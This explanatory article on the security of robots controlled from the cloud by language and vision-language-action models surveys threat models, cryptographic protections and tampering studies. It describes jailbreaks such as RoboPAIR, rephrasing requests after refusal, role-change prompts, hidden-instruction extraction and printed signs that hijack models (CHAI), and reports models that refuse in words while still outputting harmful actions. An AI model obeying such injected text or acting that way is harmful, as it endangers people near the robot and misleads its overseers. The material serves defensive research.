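# Security risks of robots that take spoken or written commands and are controlled from the cloud

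## How a robot is controlled from the cloud, and where it can be tampered with

A language-conditioned robot takes its task from a spoken or typed instruction in ordinary language. Traditional industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance, and a later generation computes its own paths from explicit mathematical models of the robot and its surroundings. *SoK*, a review of research on robot security and privacy (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes a third generation that runs on foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on a great deal of text, images and other data. A robot of this kind can attempt "put the cup on the shelf" in a kitchen it wasn't programmed for.

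Many of these neural networks need more computing power than a robot can carry, so the robot sends its instruction and camera images to remote servers, where a model, the cloud-hosted controller, chooses the actions. An attacker can cause a movement that the rightful user never asked for by sending a false instruction, doctoring an image, altering a reply or changing the model's learned parameters (its weights). *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) notes that prompt injection, meaning text, speech or imagery that a model wrongly treats as an instruction to obey, can contribute to a collision when the target is a robot, whereas in a chatbot it would only produce misleading text.

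### From the instruction to the motors

When a person tells a one-armed robot at a kitchen counter to "put the cup on the shelf", speech recognition turns the sound into text, unless the model that controls the robot accepts audio directly. The robot's cameras record the scene, and sensors measure the angle of each joint. A program on the robot packs the instruction, images and joint readings into a request and sends it to a policy server, the program that runs the model and returns actions. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, includes a policy server.

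The reply usually contains several movements, because waiting for the network before every small motion would make the arm stutter. Engineers call such a sequence an action chunk. *PhyAI* (2026), a description of software for running robot models, gives the general form:

$$a_{t:t+H-1} = \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell, s_t)$$

Here $o_t$ stands for the recent camera images, $\ell$ for the instruction, $s_t$ for the robot's state and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. The model outputs the next $H$ movements.

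An attacker can target each part of the formula. Replacing $\ell$, or getting the model to obey something that appears in $o_t$, hijacks the command. Changing the movements after the model has chosen them is output tampering. Changing $\theta$ is weight corruption, which requires no access to any message. A false $s_t$ would also do damage, because the model would compute a movement suited to an arm in a different position.

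With $H = 8$ and seven numbers per movement, a chunk is a small table. The made-up values below are for an arm that has picked up the cup and is lifting it towards the shelf. Each value is a change from the row before, except the gripper value, which runs from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open).

| Step | Forward (mm) | Left (mm) | Up (mm) | Roll (°) | Pitch (°) | Yaw (°) | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
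| 1 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

At 20 rows a second, the chunk lasts 0.4 seconds, during which the hand rises 65 mm and moves 52 mm forward. The chunk contains 56 numbers, or 224 bytes at four bytes each. If the gripper value in step 5 were 1.0 instead of 0.4, the fingers would open in mid-air and the cup would fall.

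A controller on the robot must convert each hand movement, such as "up 12 mm", into a torque for the motor at each joint. *DaDu-Corki* (2024), a study of how to speed up such robots, treats this stage as separate from the model. The controller also accounts for the arm's current position and physical constraints, so it is a natural place to enforce limits regardless of what the server sends. The arm then moves, the cameras record the new scene, and the robot sends another request, repeating the cycle until the cup is on the shelf.

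Each round starts from the result of the last one, so a small error at one step may alter the next observation and grow over a long task (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*). Feedback can also let a model recover from a small disturbance. Finding out which happens requires experiments that run for several rounds, because comparing single replies with and without an attack would not show it.

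### Planners, and models that output movements

In many language-conditioned robots, the language model writes a plan, and the robot never receives a table like the one above. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) breaks this design into four steps. First, the model splits the request into a sequence of actions (find the cup, grasp it, go to the shelf, let go). Second, software translates the sequence into calls to the robot's functions, or into a script. Third, the hardware carries out the calls. Fourth, perception software reports the outcome to the model, which can correct its plan.

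In *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), Google DeepMind tested a model that controlled a two-armed robot by writing code. The code called functions that moved each gripper to a chosen pose, opened and closed it, and read the robot's state. The model then received new images and feedback and wrote more code. Without example demonstrations, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on average across three real tasks. It never managed to fold a dress, mostly because its grasps were too imprecise.

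A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In Gong and colleagues' terms, a language model typically serves as a robot's planning module, while a VLA covers both planning and the policy, the part that picks each executable action.

A person or a second program can read a written plan and easily compare steps such as "move to shelf, open gripper" with what the user asked for. Even a manipulated planner can call only the functions that the robot offers, though this limit gives little protection if those functions include driving at full speed. A VLA leaves less to inspect. Liu and colleagues note that its picture of the world, its reasoning and its plan may never appear in explicit form, so a checking program may have only the VLA's numerical output to examine. From that output, the program can still detect that an arm will move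 too fast or too far, but it is harder to detect that the arm is reaching for the wrong cup.

Many systems now combine a planner with a VLA. The planner turns the person's command into short instructions for the VLA, and an attacker can target those instructions as they pass between the two models.

### Two cloud designs: RT-2 and Gemini Robotics

The model that gave VLAs their name already ran in the cloud. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained models that answer questions about pictures to answer with movements. They wrote each movement as a string of whole numbers: a flag that ends the task, three numbers for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. They divided the range of each of the seven quantities after the flag into 256 equal bins, so the model picks a movement the same way it picks a word. During robot tasks, they allowed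 the model to produce only valid action numbers. This guarantees that a reply is in the right format, but a harmful movement can also be in that format.

The largest version had 55 billion parameters, too many to run on a desktop computer or on the processors that robots usually carry. Brohan and colleagues ran it on a cloud service with several of Google's AI processors, and the robots queried it over the network. It produced one to three movements a second, while a version with 5 billion parameters produced about five. Each reply contained only one movement. The same service could also control several robots at once, which saves money but means that an intruder in the service would reach all of them.

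Less than two years later, *Gemini Robotics* instead split the work between a large "backbone" in the cloud, which processes the images and the instruction, and a small decoder on the robot's own computer, which produces the movements. The team cut the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The whole system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn a raw observation into a chunk of movements. Because each chunk contains many movements, the arm still receives 50 a second.

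Sending movements in chunks lets the robot keep moving while it waits for new instructions. At 50 movements a second, each movement lasts 20 milliseconds. If the robot requests its next chunk as it starts the current one, the current chunk must contain at least 13 movements to cover a delay of 250 milliseconds. The eight-row chunk for the cup would run out after 160 milliseconds. Longer chunks allow for slower networks, but they also make the robot act for longer on old images. If a long chunk is bad, the robot will carry out more of it before new images can lead to a correction.

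RT-2's cloud reply contained the movement itself. In Gemini Robotics, a local decoder produces the final movements, so an attacker on the network would have to change the decoder's input and probably could not set a single gripper value as precisely as in the table above. The decoder does not verify where its input came from, though, so it would convert a forged reply into motion as smoothly as a genuine one.

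### Which models run where

Three arrangements are in use at the end of 2026. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from November, distinguishes robots that carry a compressed model on board, robots that do all their computing in a data centre, and hybrids that run slow deliberation in the cloud and fast reflexes on the robot. Time is the main constraint. Fast control loops run tens of times a second, which allows tens of milliseconds per cycle, while a round trip to the cloud averages about 100 milliseconds, not counting stalls in the connection. Model size, however, favours the cloud. The open model OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters, while one action predictor that runs in real time on board has 7.4 million.

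A common compromise between running the model on the robot and running it in the cloud is to use a server in the same building. Such a server can hold a larger model than the robot can and share it among several robots, but this adds some delay and queueing, according to *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field. For security, the server is more like the cloud than the robot, because requests and replies still cross a network that someone else may have joined.

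Google's current robotics models run in different places. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), published in July 2026, presents a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, and two VLAs. The planner is a cloud service that customers use through a programming interface, with no particular hardware required (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can stream video, audio and text to the planner, which calls VLAs or navigation software as tools. The smaller VLA, On-Device 2, runs on the robot, for uses that cannot depend on a connection. Parada does not specify where the main VLA runs. The 2025 model was split between the cloud and a decoder, but its successors may work differently. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the newest of these successors on November 10.

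Running the VLA on the robot removes one network link but leaves others. A robot that pairs On-Device 2 with the cloud planner still sends its user's words and camera images to a remote service and acts on the response. The model's weights also have to be delivered to the robot. Running the model locally does not by itself make it safe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model's official description, recommends separate low-level controllers to avoid collisions and control force, along with safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

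### The points of attack

Security engineers usually begin with a threat model, which describes a system's parts, whom its owners trust and what an attacker might be able to do. In April 2026, Nagaraja and colleagues published the most useful one so far for cloud-controlled robots. Their example is a wheeled or tracked ground robot with a planner. An on-site computer, called the edge server, collects the user's instruction and the camera data and sends them to a language model in the cloud. The server then turns the resulting plan into commands and sends these to the robot by radio.

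Nagaraja and colleagues draw two trust boundaries around the parts of the system that the owner controls, one around the edge server and one around the robot. The user, the cloud model, an external camera, outside information services and the physical surroundings are outside both. Data crosses the boundaries in six places, and the team checked each one using a standard checklist called STRIDE: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), disclosure of information, denial of service and gaining extra privileges. The table lists the crossings with some of the threats the team found.

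| Crossing | What passes | What can go wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| User and edge server | Instructions in, status reports out | Hidden additions to an instruction; a stolen login; a false "all well" that conceals unsafe behaviour |
| Edge server and cloud model | Instruction and scene out, plan back | A substituted plan; redirection to an impostor server |
| External camera to edge server | Video | A fake stream; obstacles added or erased; written text that the model obeys |
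| Outside services, reached by the edge server or by the cloud model | Maps, weather, site rules | False data; an instruction hidden in an answer |
| Edge server and robot | Commands out, sensor data back | Altered commands; old commands sent again; jamming |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, observation in | Deceptive signs; false GPS signals; blinded cameras |

There are six classes of attacker, but they do not match the six crossings one to one. Someone near the network can read, inject or change traffic, for example through a man-in-the-middle attack, which intercepts messages between two parties and passes on altered ones. An outside service may be malicious or under an intruder's control, and so may a source of images. A user may enter a harmful instruction, either deliberately or unknowingly, for instance by pasting text from elsewhere. A person with long physical access to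 the robot can insert hardware between the camera and the computer. Finally, Nagaraja and colleagues treat the cloud model itself as untrusted because its output may be unsafe even when nobody has attacked it.

The paper also traces three attacks from the point of entry to the robot's wheels. In the first, a user's crafted instruction reaches the cloud model and yields an unsafe plan. In the second, the instruction is text in view of the external camera. In the third, the cloud model consults an outside service while reasoning, and the answer contains a planted rule, such as a notice that obstacle avoidance no longer applies in this zone. This attack is the least visible because the exchange takes place entirely on the provider's side, so the edge server has no record of it. In all three cases, the plan then travels to the robot through components that check its format but not its safety.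 The paper calls the missing safeguard a "semantic firewall".

Nagaraja and colleagues tie each path to attacks that other researchers have published, but they did not test the paths on a physical robot. The architecture they drew has no safety check, though a real product may have one. Their planner also differs from a VLA behind a policy server, where the server's reply may itself be the movement command. In that case, the crossing that returns a plan and the crossing that delivers commands become one. This leaves fewer places to attack, but it also means that no intermediate computer can check a forged reply before it reaches the arm, unless the robot's own controller does so.

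They exclude corrupted weights because they assume that the operator rents the language model from another company and controls neither its training nor its parameters. That is reasonable for a rented planner, but it leaves out a large part of the danger for anyone who downloads a VLA, adapts it and runs it on their own server. A model with altered weights returns a wrong reply even when the instruction is genuine and neither message is altered in transit. Liu and colleagues do include this case, as the first of twelve places where an attack can enter.

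They class each attack by the first boundary the attacker crosses, whatever its final effect. This is useful because attacks with the same effect may need defences that have almost nothing in common. For example, a robot may drop and break a cup because of a false instruction, a sign in the kitchen, a changed gripper value or a changed model weight.

### What encryption, hashes, codes and signatures provide

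Several of the crossings are ordinary communication links, for which cryptography has well-understood tools. These tools protect four separate properties that people often fail to distinguish when they call a link "secure".

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read a message. Without it, an eavesdropper on the camera stream learns the layout of a building and who is inside. Integrity means that the message arrives unaltered, and authenticity means that it comes from the sender it names. An impostor server that answers in place of the real one violates authenticity even if its messages arrive unaltered. Freshness means that the message was sent recently. Without it, an attacker can record a command to lower the arm while the counter is empty and send it again a minute later, when someone's hand is there.

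Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, but it does not by itself protect the message from being changed. With some ciphers, flipping one bit of the scrambled message flips the same bit of the readable one, so an attacker who knows the position of the gripper value could change it without reading the message. Modern systems therefore use authenticated encryption, which also lets the receiver detect changes.

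A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from any piece of data. Changing one number in the cup's chunk produces a completely different hash. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who replaces the chunk can compute a new hash for it. A hash helps when the receiver already has the correct value from a source the attacker cannot reach, as when a robot checks a file of weights against a hash stored in protected memory.

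A message authentication code uses a secret key shared by the server and the robot. The server uses the key to compute a short tag from the chunk, and the robot repeats the computation and discards the chunk if the tags differ. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid tag, so the code provides both integrity and authenticity. Because both sides can produce the same tags, a tag cannot prove to an outsider which of them sent a message. If a manufacturer puts the same key in a whole fleet, someone who takes one robot apart may be able to extract the key and forge messages to all the others.

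A digital signature avoids both difficulties by using a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This suits a company that distributes one set of weights to thousands of robots. Signatures could also help with a weakness that Nagaraja and colleagues found at every crossing. No component kept signed records of what it had processed, and the cloud service gave no cryptographic proof of which reply it had generated. After an accident, investigators could not have determined whether the cause was a bad instruction, a bad plan, a false image or a change made on the network.

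None of these tools gives freshness, because a valid tag or signature stays valid when someone replays it. The usual remedy is to include something that changes. Suppose the robot numbers its requests, and the server computes its tag from the number and the chunk together:

$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{MAC}_k(4017 \,\|\, \text{chunk})$$

where $k$ is the shared key and $\|$ means "followed by". The robot accepts this reply once, in answer to request 4017, and rejects it ever after. An attacker cannot renumber an old chunk without the key.

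Standard protocols such as TLS, which protects most web traffic, combine these functions, but they add some delay and require keys to be managed. They protect data only in transit between two endpoints. If an intruder controls the policy server, it will put valid tags on harmful chunks, and if the model has mistakenly obeyed a sign in the kitchen, the protocol will deliver the resulting commands intact. Cryptography also cannot keep a jammed radio link open. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that a robot without a fail-safe may then keep executing its last action indefinitely. This is one reason *Physical AI* keeps timeouts and action validation on the local side even where the reasoning is remote.

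## 2015 to 2021: altered commands in remote robots before language models

Robots took commands over networks long before any of those commands came from language models, and by 2015 researchers had shown that an intruder on the network could change them. In the experiments below, a person or a conventional program chose the robot's movements, so the researchers knew the correct command and could measure the effect of changing it.

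### The Raven II surgical robot

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, attacked the Raven II, a two-armed research robot for remote surgery. The operator's console sends about 1,000 packets a second, each containing small changes in position, rotation and grip, and the robot returns video and touch feedback. The team connected the console and the robot through a network hub and plugged an attacking computer into the same network. Twenty engineering students used the robot to move three rubber blocks from one side of a pegboard to the other, a simplified surgical training exercise.

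For most of the attacks, the computer was between the console and the robot as a man in the middle. When it shuffled the packets, the robot skipped those that arrived out of order and its arms jerked. When it dropped 55% of the packets at random, the robot still worked but had trouble grasping. When it dropped 90%, the robot was almost unusable.

The team delayed both the commands and the feedback, usually by a few tenths of a second at a time, which made the task take about five times as long on average. The paper lists times for three students, who needed 33 to 65 seconds without a delay and 72 to 745 seconds with one.

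The computer also rewrote the commands, changing positions and rotations, swapping "open" and "close" for the grippers, and at one point fully inverting both arms. Changing the grip in a single packet could disrupt the task. Changes in position were the hardest to notice, as long as they stayed within the robot's permitted range. Five students rated these attacks, and all finished the task. They adapted within 1 to 1.5 seconds, even to full inversion, though random combinations of changes led to dropped blocks and emergency stops.

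Bonaci and colleagues then took over the robot without blocking the real operator's packets. The Raven II accepted valid packets from any source and acted on those with the highest sequence numbers, so forged packets that looked newer than the operator's took precedence. Because the packets carried no authentication, an attacker could make up the numbers.

An attacker could also trigger the emergency stop with a single forged packet commanding a movement that was too fast or out of bounds. Sending such packets repeatedly kept the robot from restarting. The safety check prevented the dangerous movement, as intended, but it also gave the attacker an easy way to halt an operation.

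The team tested how much processing power and memory encryption would use by running AES, a standard method, on a separate desktop-class computer between the two ends. Processor use did not noticeably increase, and memory use rose by about 3,000 kilobytes. They concluded that any remotely operated robot on a public network should at least authenticate every packet. They doubted that encrypting the whole feedback channel was practical, because video contains so much data and has to arrive in real time. They also suggested adding checksums to the protocol, but an attacker can recompute a checksum as easily as a hash.

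Network authentication cannot stop an attacker from altering a command after it reaches the robot. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) demonstrated such an attack on the Raven II's control system in *Targeted attacks on teleoperated surgical robots*. Their attack inferred when surgery had reached a critical moment and only then injected commands. It evaded the robot's safety checks and could make the arms jump.

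### An industrial robot controller

In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues examined ABB's six-jointed IRB140 factory arm and its IRC5 controller in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. They found software flaws that let a remote attacker without a valid login take over the controller completely. They also described five ways such an attacker could attack the arm: altering the control settings, the operator's display, the robot's actual operating state, the task program or the sensor calibration.

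A joint's gain determines how strongly its motor responds to an error in position. In one experiment, the team changed only the gain of the arm's first joint, cutting it in half. This shifted the arm's path from its programmed straight line by less than 2 mm, which an observer might miss but can be enough to ruin a machined part. Like corrupting a model's weights, this attack altered the rule that produces the commands and left the operator's messages unchanged.

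In another experiment, the team modified the handheld control panel's software so that it showed manual mode with the motors off while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. A worker who relied on the display might have stepped within reach of a live robot. The team recommended confirming critical changes with a switch wired directly to the controller, because malicious software on the panel could not operate it.

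The researchers did not run the attacks most likely to break the arm. Instead, a technician who normally operated it reviewed the altered settings and confirmed that their effects would be destructive. ABB patched or mitigated all the vulnerabilities the researchers reported.

Quarta and colleagues used search engines that index internet-connected devices to find 28 industrial robots with exposed file-transfer servers. They also surveyed 50 specialists, of whom 20 replied. About 30% of those who replied had robots accessible from the internet, and 76% had never had a professional security assessment. These percentages are only a rough guide to the industry because so few people replied.

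### Research robots open to the internet

Many research robots run the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange sensor readings and commands through named channels. A central program, the master, lets them find each other. The designers of ROS deliberately left out security because they were not security experts and did not clearly understand the threats. The master trusts every program that connects, which is reasonable on a closed laboratory network but dangerous on the internet.

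In *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018), DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues looked for exposed ROS masters at about 3.7 billion public IP addresses. They ran three scans between December 2017 and January 2018.

| What the exposed ROS system appeared to be | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with sensors and moving parts | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Simulation only | 37 | 32 | 21 |
| Sensors only | 24 | 28 | 18 |
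| Master with nothing running | 37 | 29 | 26 |
| Other or unclassified | 27 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 144 | 122 | 102 |

The systems were in 28 countries, and over 70% had addresses at universities or research institutes. Adding the totals would count some systems more than once, because 41 appeared in all three scans and another 48 in two. The classification is approximate because the team read only the channel names, to avoid moving anything or spying on anyone, and did not check for real hardware behind them.

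The researchers tested one robot with its owners' permission. From another university, they viewed images from a camera on a University of Washington robot, played sounds through it and moved its neck. To move the neck, they needed a file describing the command format, and the laboratory gave them that file. Not having it had delayed them, but its absence was not a security measure, and they thought an attacker might be able to reconstruct it.

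Their scan also found one of their own robots, a two-armed Baxter, because they had forgotten to close a connection opened for an earlier project. From outside, they could send it joint positions and change its control gains, the kind of setting Quarta and colleagues had altered on the factory arm. They recommended firewalls and virtual private networks, which admit only authorised computers. ROS 2, the successor to ROS, offers built-in security, but researchers later found flaws in it.

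### The mathematics of a changed command

Control engineers describe these attacks in a form that applies equally to a surgical robot and a water tank. If $u(t)$ is the command that the controller sends at time $t$, the motors receive

$$u'(t) = u(t) + d(t)$$

where $d(t)$ is the attacker's change. Without an attack, $d(t)$ is zero. When Bonaci and colleagues inverted an arm's movements, the robot received $-u(t)$, so $d(t)$ was $-2u(t)$.

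In a replay, the motors receive an old command:

$$u'(t) = u(t-k)$$

Here $k$ is the age of the command. A constant delay has the same form, with a small $k$. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) generalizes both formulas to attackers who can reach only some of the commands and sensor readings. It classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the machine, which data they can read and which data they can change. A replay attacker must be able to record and resend data but doesn't need to know how the machine works.

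An attacker can falsify sensor readings in the same way. If $y(t)$ is the true reading, the controller receives $y'(t) = y(t) + e(t)$, where $e(t)$ is the error the attacker adds. Teixeira and colleagues describe an attack that sends the controller old, normal readings while something else happens to the machine. They give Stuxnet, malware that targeted industrial controllers, as an example.

### What feedback corrects and what false readings hide

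Suppose a robot arm is meant to hold its hand at a target position, and at each step the controller moves the hand back by half of any error it measures. An attacker adds 1 mm to every movement. Without feedback, the hand would be 20 mm off after 20 steps, but with feedback it settles 2 mm from the target, where the controller's 1 mm correction at each step cancels the attacker's addition. Many industrial controllers also add up past errors, which can remove such a constant offset entirely.

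The students operating the Raven II provided this kind of feedback themselves. When they saw an arm go the wrong way, they moved their hands to compensate. Delays did more damage because they made this feedback late, so the students were correcting positions the arms had already left. Feedback also works only after an error has begun, so it can bring a robot's hand back to its path but cannot undo some errors, such as dropping a cup.

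False sensor readings make the controller's corrections create errors. If the sensor reports the hand 5 mm to the right of its true position, the controller moves it 5 mm too far to the left and then reports no error. An attacker who controls both commands and readings can do more harm, for example by adding 1 mm to each movement and subtracting the accumulated drift from each reading. After 20 steps the hand would be 20 mm off, while every reading showed it on target. Control engineers call this a covert attack, and *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) notes that it requires access to both sensors and actuators. The attacker must also know the machine well enough to calculate the false readings.

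In some machines, symmetry makes the calculation trivial. Kwon, Kawase and colleagues (2024), in *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System*, linked a robot arm in Atlanta, moved by hand, to a matching arm in Tokyo. They reversed left and right in the signals in both directions. The Tokyo arm turned the wrong way, but the positions and forces sent back matched what the operator expected, although a camera view of the arm would have exposed the reversal. The attack works for rotation about a vertical axis because the arm's equations of motion are the same in mirror image. It fails for vertical movement unless the arm compensates for gravity locally.

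The signals in that experiment were encrypted with a scheme that allows calculations on encrypted numbers, so an attacker could multiply a number without knowing the key. The team assumed that any multiplier would work and simulated the attacker inside their own control software, so they did not show a complete break-in. Authenticating each message would have exposed the change.

A common defence compares each reading with a prediction. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2016, reviews monitors that model a machine's normal behaviour and look for departures from it. Noise in normal behaviour makes attacks harder for these monitors to detect. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), standard tests detect only 35–75% of false-data attacks in typical robotic settings if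 operators accept a 5% false-alarm rate.

Even that rate may be far too high. The monitor studied in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026) makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so a 5% rate would mean about 790 false alarms an hour. The researchers added artificial attacks to recorded data from a real Raven II. They considered errors of up to 1 mm clinically acceptable, and the monitor could detect a sudden shift that moved the tool by much less than that. The same shift could escape detection if it built up gradually, because each short stretch of data looked normal.

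### What these designs assumed

These systems sent commands as numbers, which can be checked against limits. The Raven II, for example, could reject a movement as too fast without using any information about the operator's intent. An instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" cannot be checked this way. The motors still receive numbers, though, so the formulas for altering commands apply unchanged to an action chunk, and researchers have since tampered with models' outputs in this way.

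The Raven II also had a person watching every movement, who noticed and compensated for most attacks. When a cloud-hosted controller replaces that person, any correction has to come from the model or from separate safety software. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about autonomous surgery, where no surgeon is present to catch what a monitor misses.

A factory arm repeats a program that engineers wrote in advance, so Quarta and colleagues could measure a 2 mm deviation from a known path. They recommended that factories sign task programs so that the controller can reject altered ones. A vision-language-action model (VLA) generates a new path each time, often with no correct path on file for comparison. Its owner can still sign the weights, but nobody can review and sign the task in advance because it arrives while the robot is running. Gong and colleagues treat insecure channels and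 deceptive sensor signals as threats carried over from earlier robots, and misread goals and poisoned context as threats that the models add.

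## From 2022: hijacking a robot through the words and images it is given

Conventional robot software keeps commands and sensor readings apart. The Raven II received movement commands in one stream of packets and sent video back in another, so nothing in view of its cameras could move its arms. A language model receives commands and sensor readings in the same input, with no reliable marker of which words it should follow.

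In *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4o in control of a simulated wheeled robot. For each movement, their software built a prompt from a task description, the operator's instruction, a camera image, an image of the distances measured by LiDAR (a laser range sensor) and the previous command. The team attacked only through the typed instruction, but an order written on a wall would have entered the same prompt through the camera image.

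Perez and Ribeiro were the first to describe prompt injection systematically, in 2022, as Dorzhiev recounts in *RIPA* (2026). It was then a problem for software that handled text, and robotics groups were just starting to use language models as planners.

An encrypted and authenticated channel does not help against a planted note, because it transmits a photograph of the note like any other image. A valid authentication tag can be used to verify that the image came from the robot, but not who wrote the note.

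User authentication, such as a login or voice recognition, stops some of these attacks, depending on who supplied the words.

| Source of the harmful words | Example | Can user authentication stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who gives the robot commands | A passer-by speaks near its microphone | Yes, if every route that accepts instructions checks identity |
| The rightful user | An owner tells the robot to hit someone | No, because the login is genuine |
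| A third party who plants text in the surroundings | A sign or label in view of the camera | No, because the writer never logs in |

### Harmful requests from the user: RoboPAIR and BadRobot

AI companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues automated the search for such prompts with a program called RoboPAIR. One language model writes a prompt, and the robot's model answers it. Another model scores how harmful the answer is, and another checks that any code in it uses functions the robot has. The first model uses the scores to write a better prompt, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds.

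The third model made a large difference. PAIR, the chatbot attack on which the team based RoboPAIR, often produced code that called functions the robot did not have. A harmful plan has no effect unless the robot can run it, a requirement that Huang and colleagues call "policy executability".

The team tested Nvidia's Dolphins driving model, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with a GPT-4o planner, and the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that used GPT-3.5. They chose seven harmful tasks for each system, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each method five times per task.

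| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Same request with fewer details, after a refusal | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| PAIR | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

An attack on Dolphins counted as a success if the model wrote a dangerous driving plan for a short video clip, with no car attached, whereas the Go2 had to carry out the movements. To prepare the Go2 attacks, the team got the robot to reveal its hidden instructions, ran the search against a copy of the setup, and then gave the resulting prompts to the real robot through Unitree's phone app. Choi reported in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that all of this took only days. Robey and colleagues told the manufacturers and leading AI companies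 about their findings before publishing.

The attack in the second row of the table is more worrying than the one in the last row, because it needed no search. After a refusal, the researchers repeated the request without the details that made it sound harmful, and the robots complied in 101 of 105 attempts. The words alone may not be enough to tell whether a command is safe, since walking forward is harmless in an empty room but dangerous when someone is in the way. The researchers also got the Go2's model to call a function that switched off obstacle avoidance.

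The researchers controlled the Go2 as its owners would, through the official app. A login would have let every one of these prompts through.

*BadRobot* (2024) took a similar approach, with 277 harmful requests that covered physical harm, invasion of privacy, fraud and other misconduct. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the attacks were made through spoken conversation. One attack gave the robot a new role in which the request seemed acceptable, and another described the harmful act in innocent words. A third exploited mismatches between what a robot says and what it does. The model that controls such a robot produces both a reply to the user and a list of actions, and it can refuse in the reply while still listing the actions. The robot's software runs the list, so someone who heard only the refusal would believe that the safeguard had worked.

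In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated these attacks in October in a household simulator, using 300 harmful instructions. With GPT-4o as the planner and no added protection, the attack that asks for actions despite a refusal led to the harmful outcome in 48.1% of attempts, including those in which the model also refused in words. The rate was 55.3% for the role-changing attack, 32.4% for the innocent wording and 49.7% for RoboPAIR.

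RoboPAIR's success rate fell from 100% to about half, but this does not show that robots have become safer, because the two studies measured success differently. Robey and colleagues counted plans and short movements, while Wang and colleagues mostly looked for a harmful end result in the simulator, such as a fire. The planner Wang and colleagues used completed only 64.8% of safe tasks, so some harmful attempts probably failed because it was unreliable. They found largely the same pattern with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model. Neither model is among the best at the end of 2026, but Dorzhiev and a team at the Black Hat security conference have attacked newer models.

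### Signs that give orders: CHAI

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who only place a printed sign where the robot's camera will see it, without touching the robot or accessing its network or login. The team assumed that the attacker knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can query the same model beforehand, but cannot see its weights.

A plain sign with an order on it often failed. In one test, GPT-4o ignored a sign telling a car to proceed past pedestrians but obeyed the same word in different colours. The attacker also does not know exactly which picture the robot will take, so one sign has to work from many viewpoints. The team measured a design $\pi$, meaning its wording and colours, by the share of $n$ pictures in which it worked:

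$$\text{success rate}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)) = y^t\right]$$

Here $g$ adds the sign to picture $I_i$, $p$ is the robot's normal prompt, $f$ is the model and $y^t$ is the output the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives that output and 0 otherwise. A language model first proposed phrases and learned from the results which ones worked. A second search then tried combinations of phrase and colour, and kept sampling near the best ones.

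The targets were a drone choosing a rooftop for an emergency landing, a drone looking for a particular car, and a driving system deciding whether to stop. The table gives results for GPT-4o and for InternVL, an open model small enough to run on a vehicle. The first three rows use pictures that were not used in the search. The last two use photographs from a small robot car facing an obstacle, with a real printed sign. The "no sign" columns show how often the model gave the output the attacker wanted when there was no sign.

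| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
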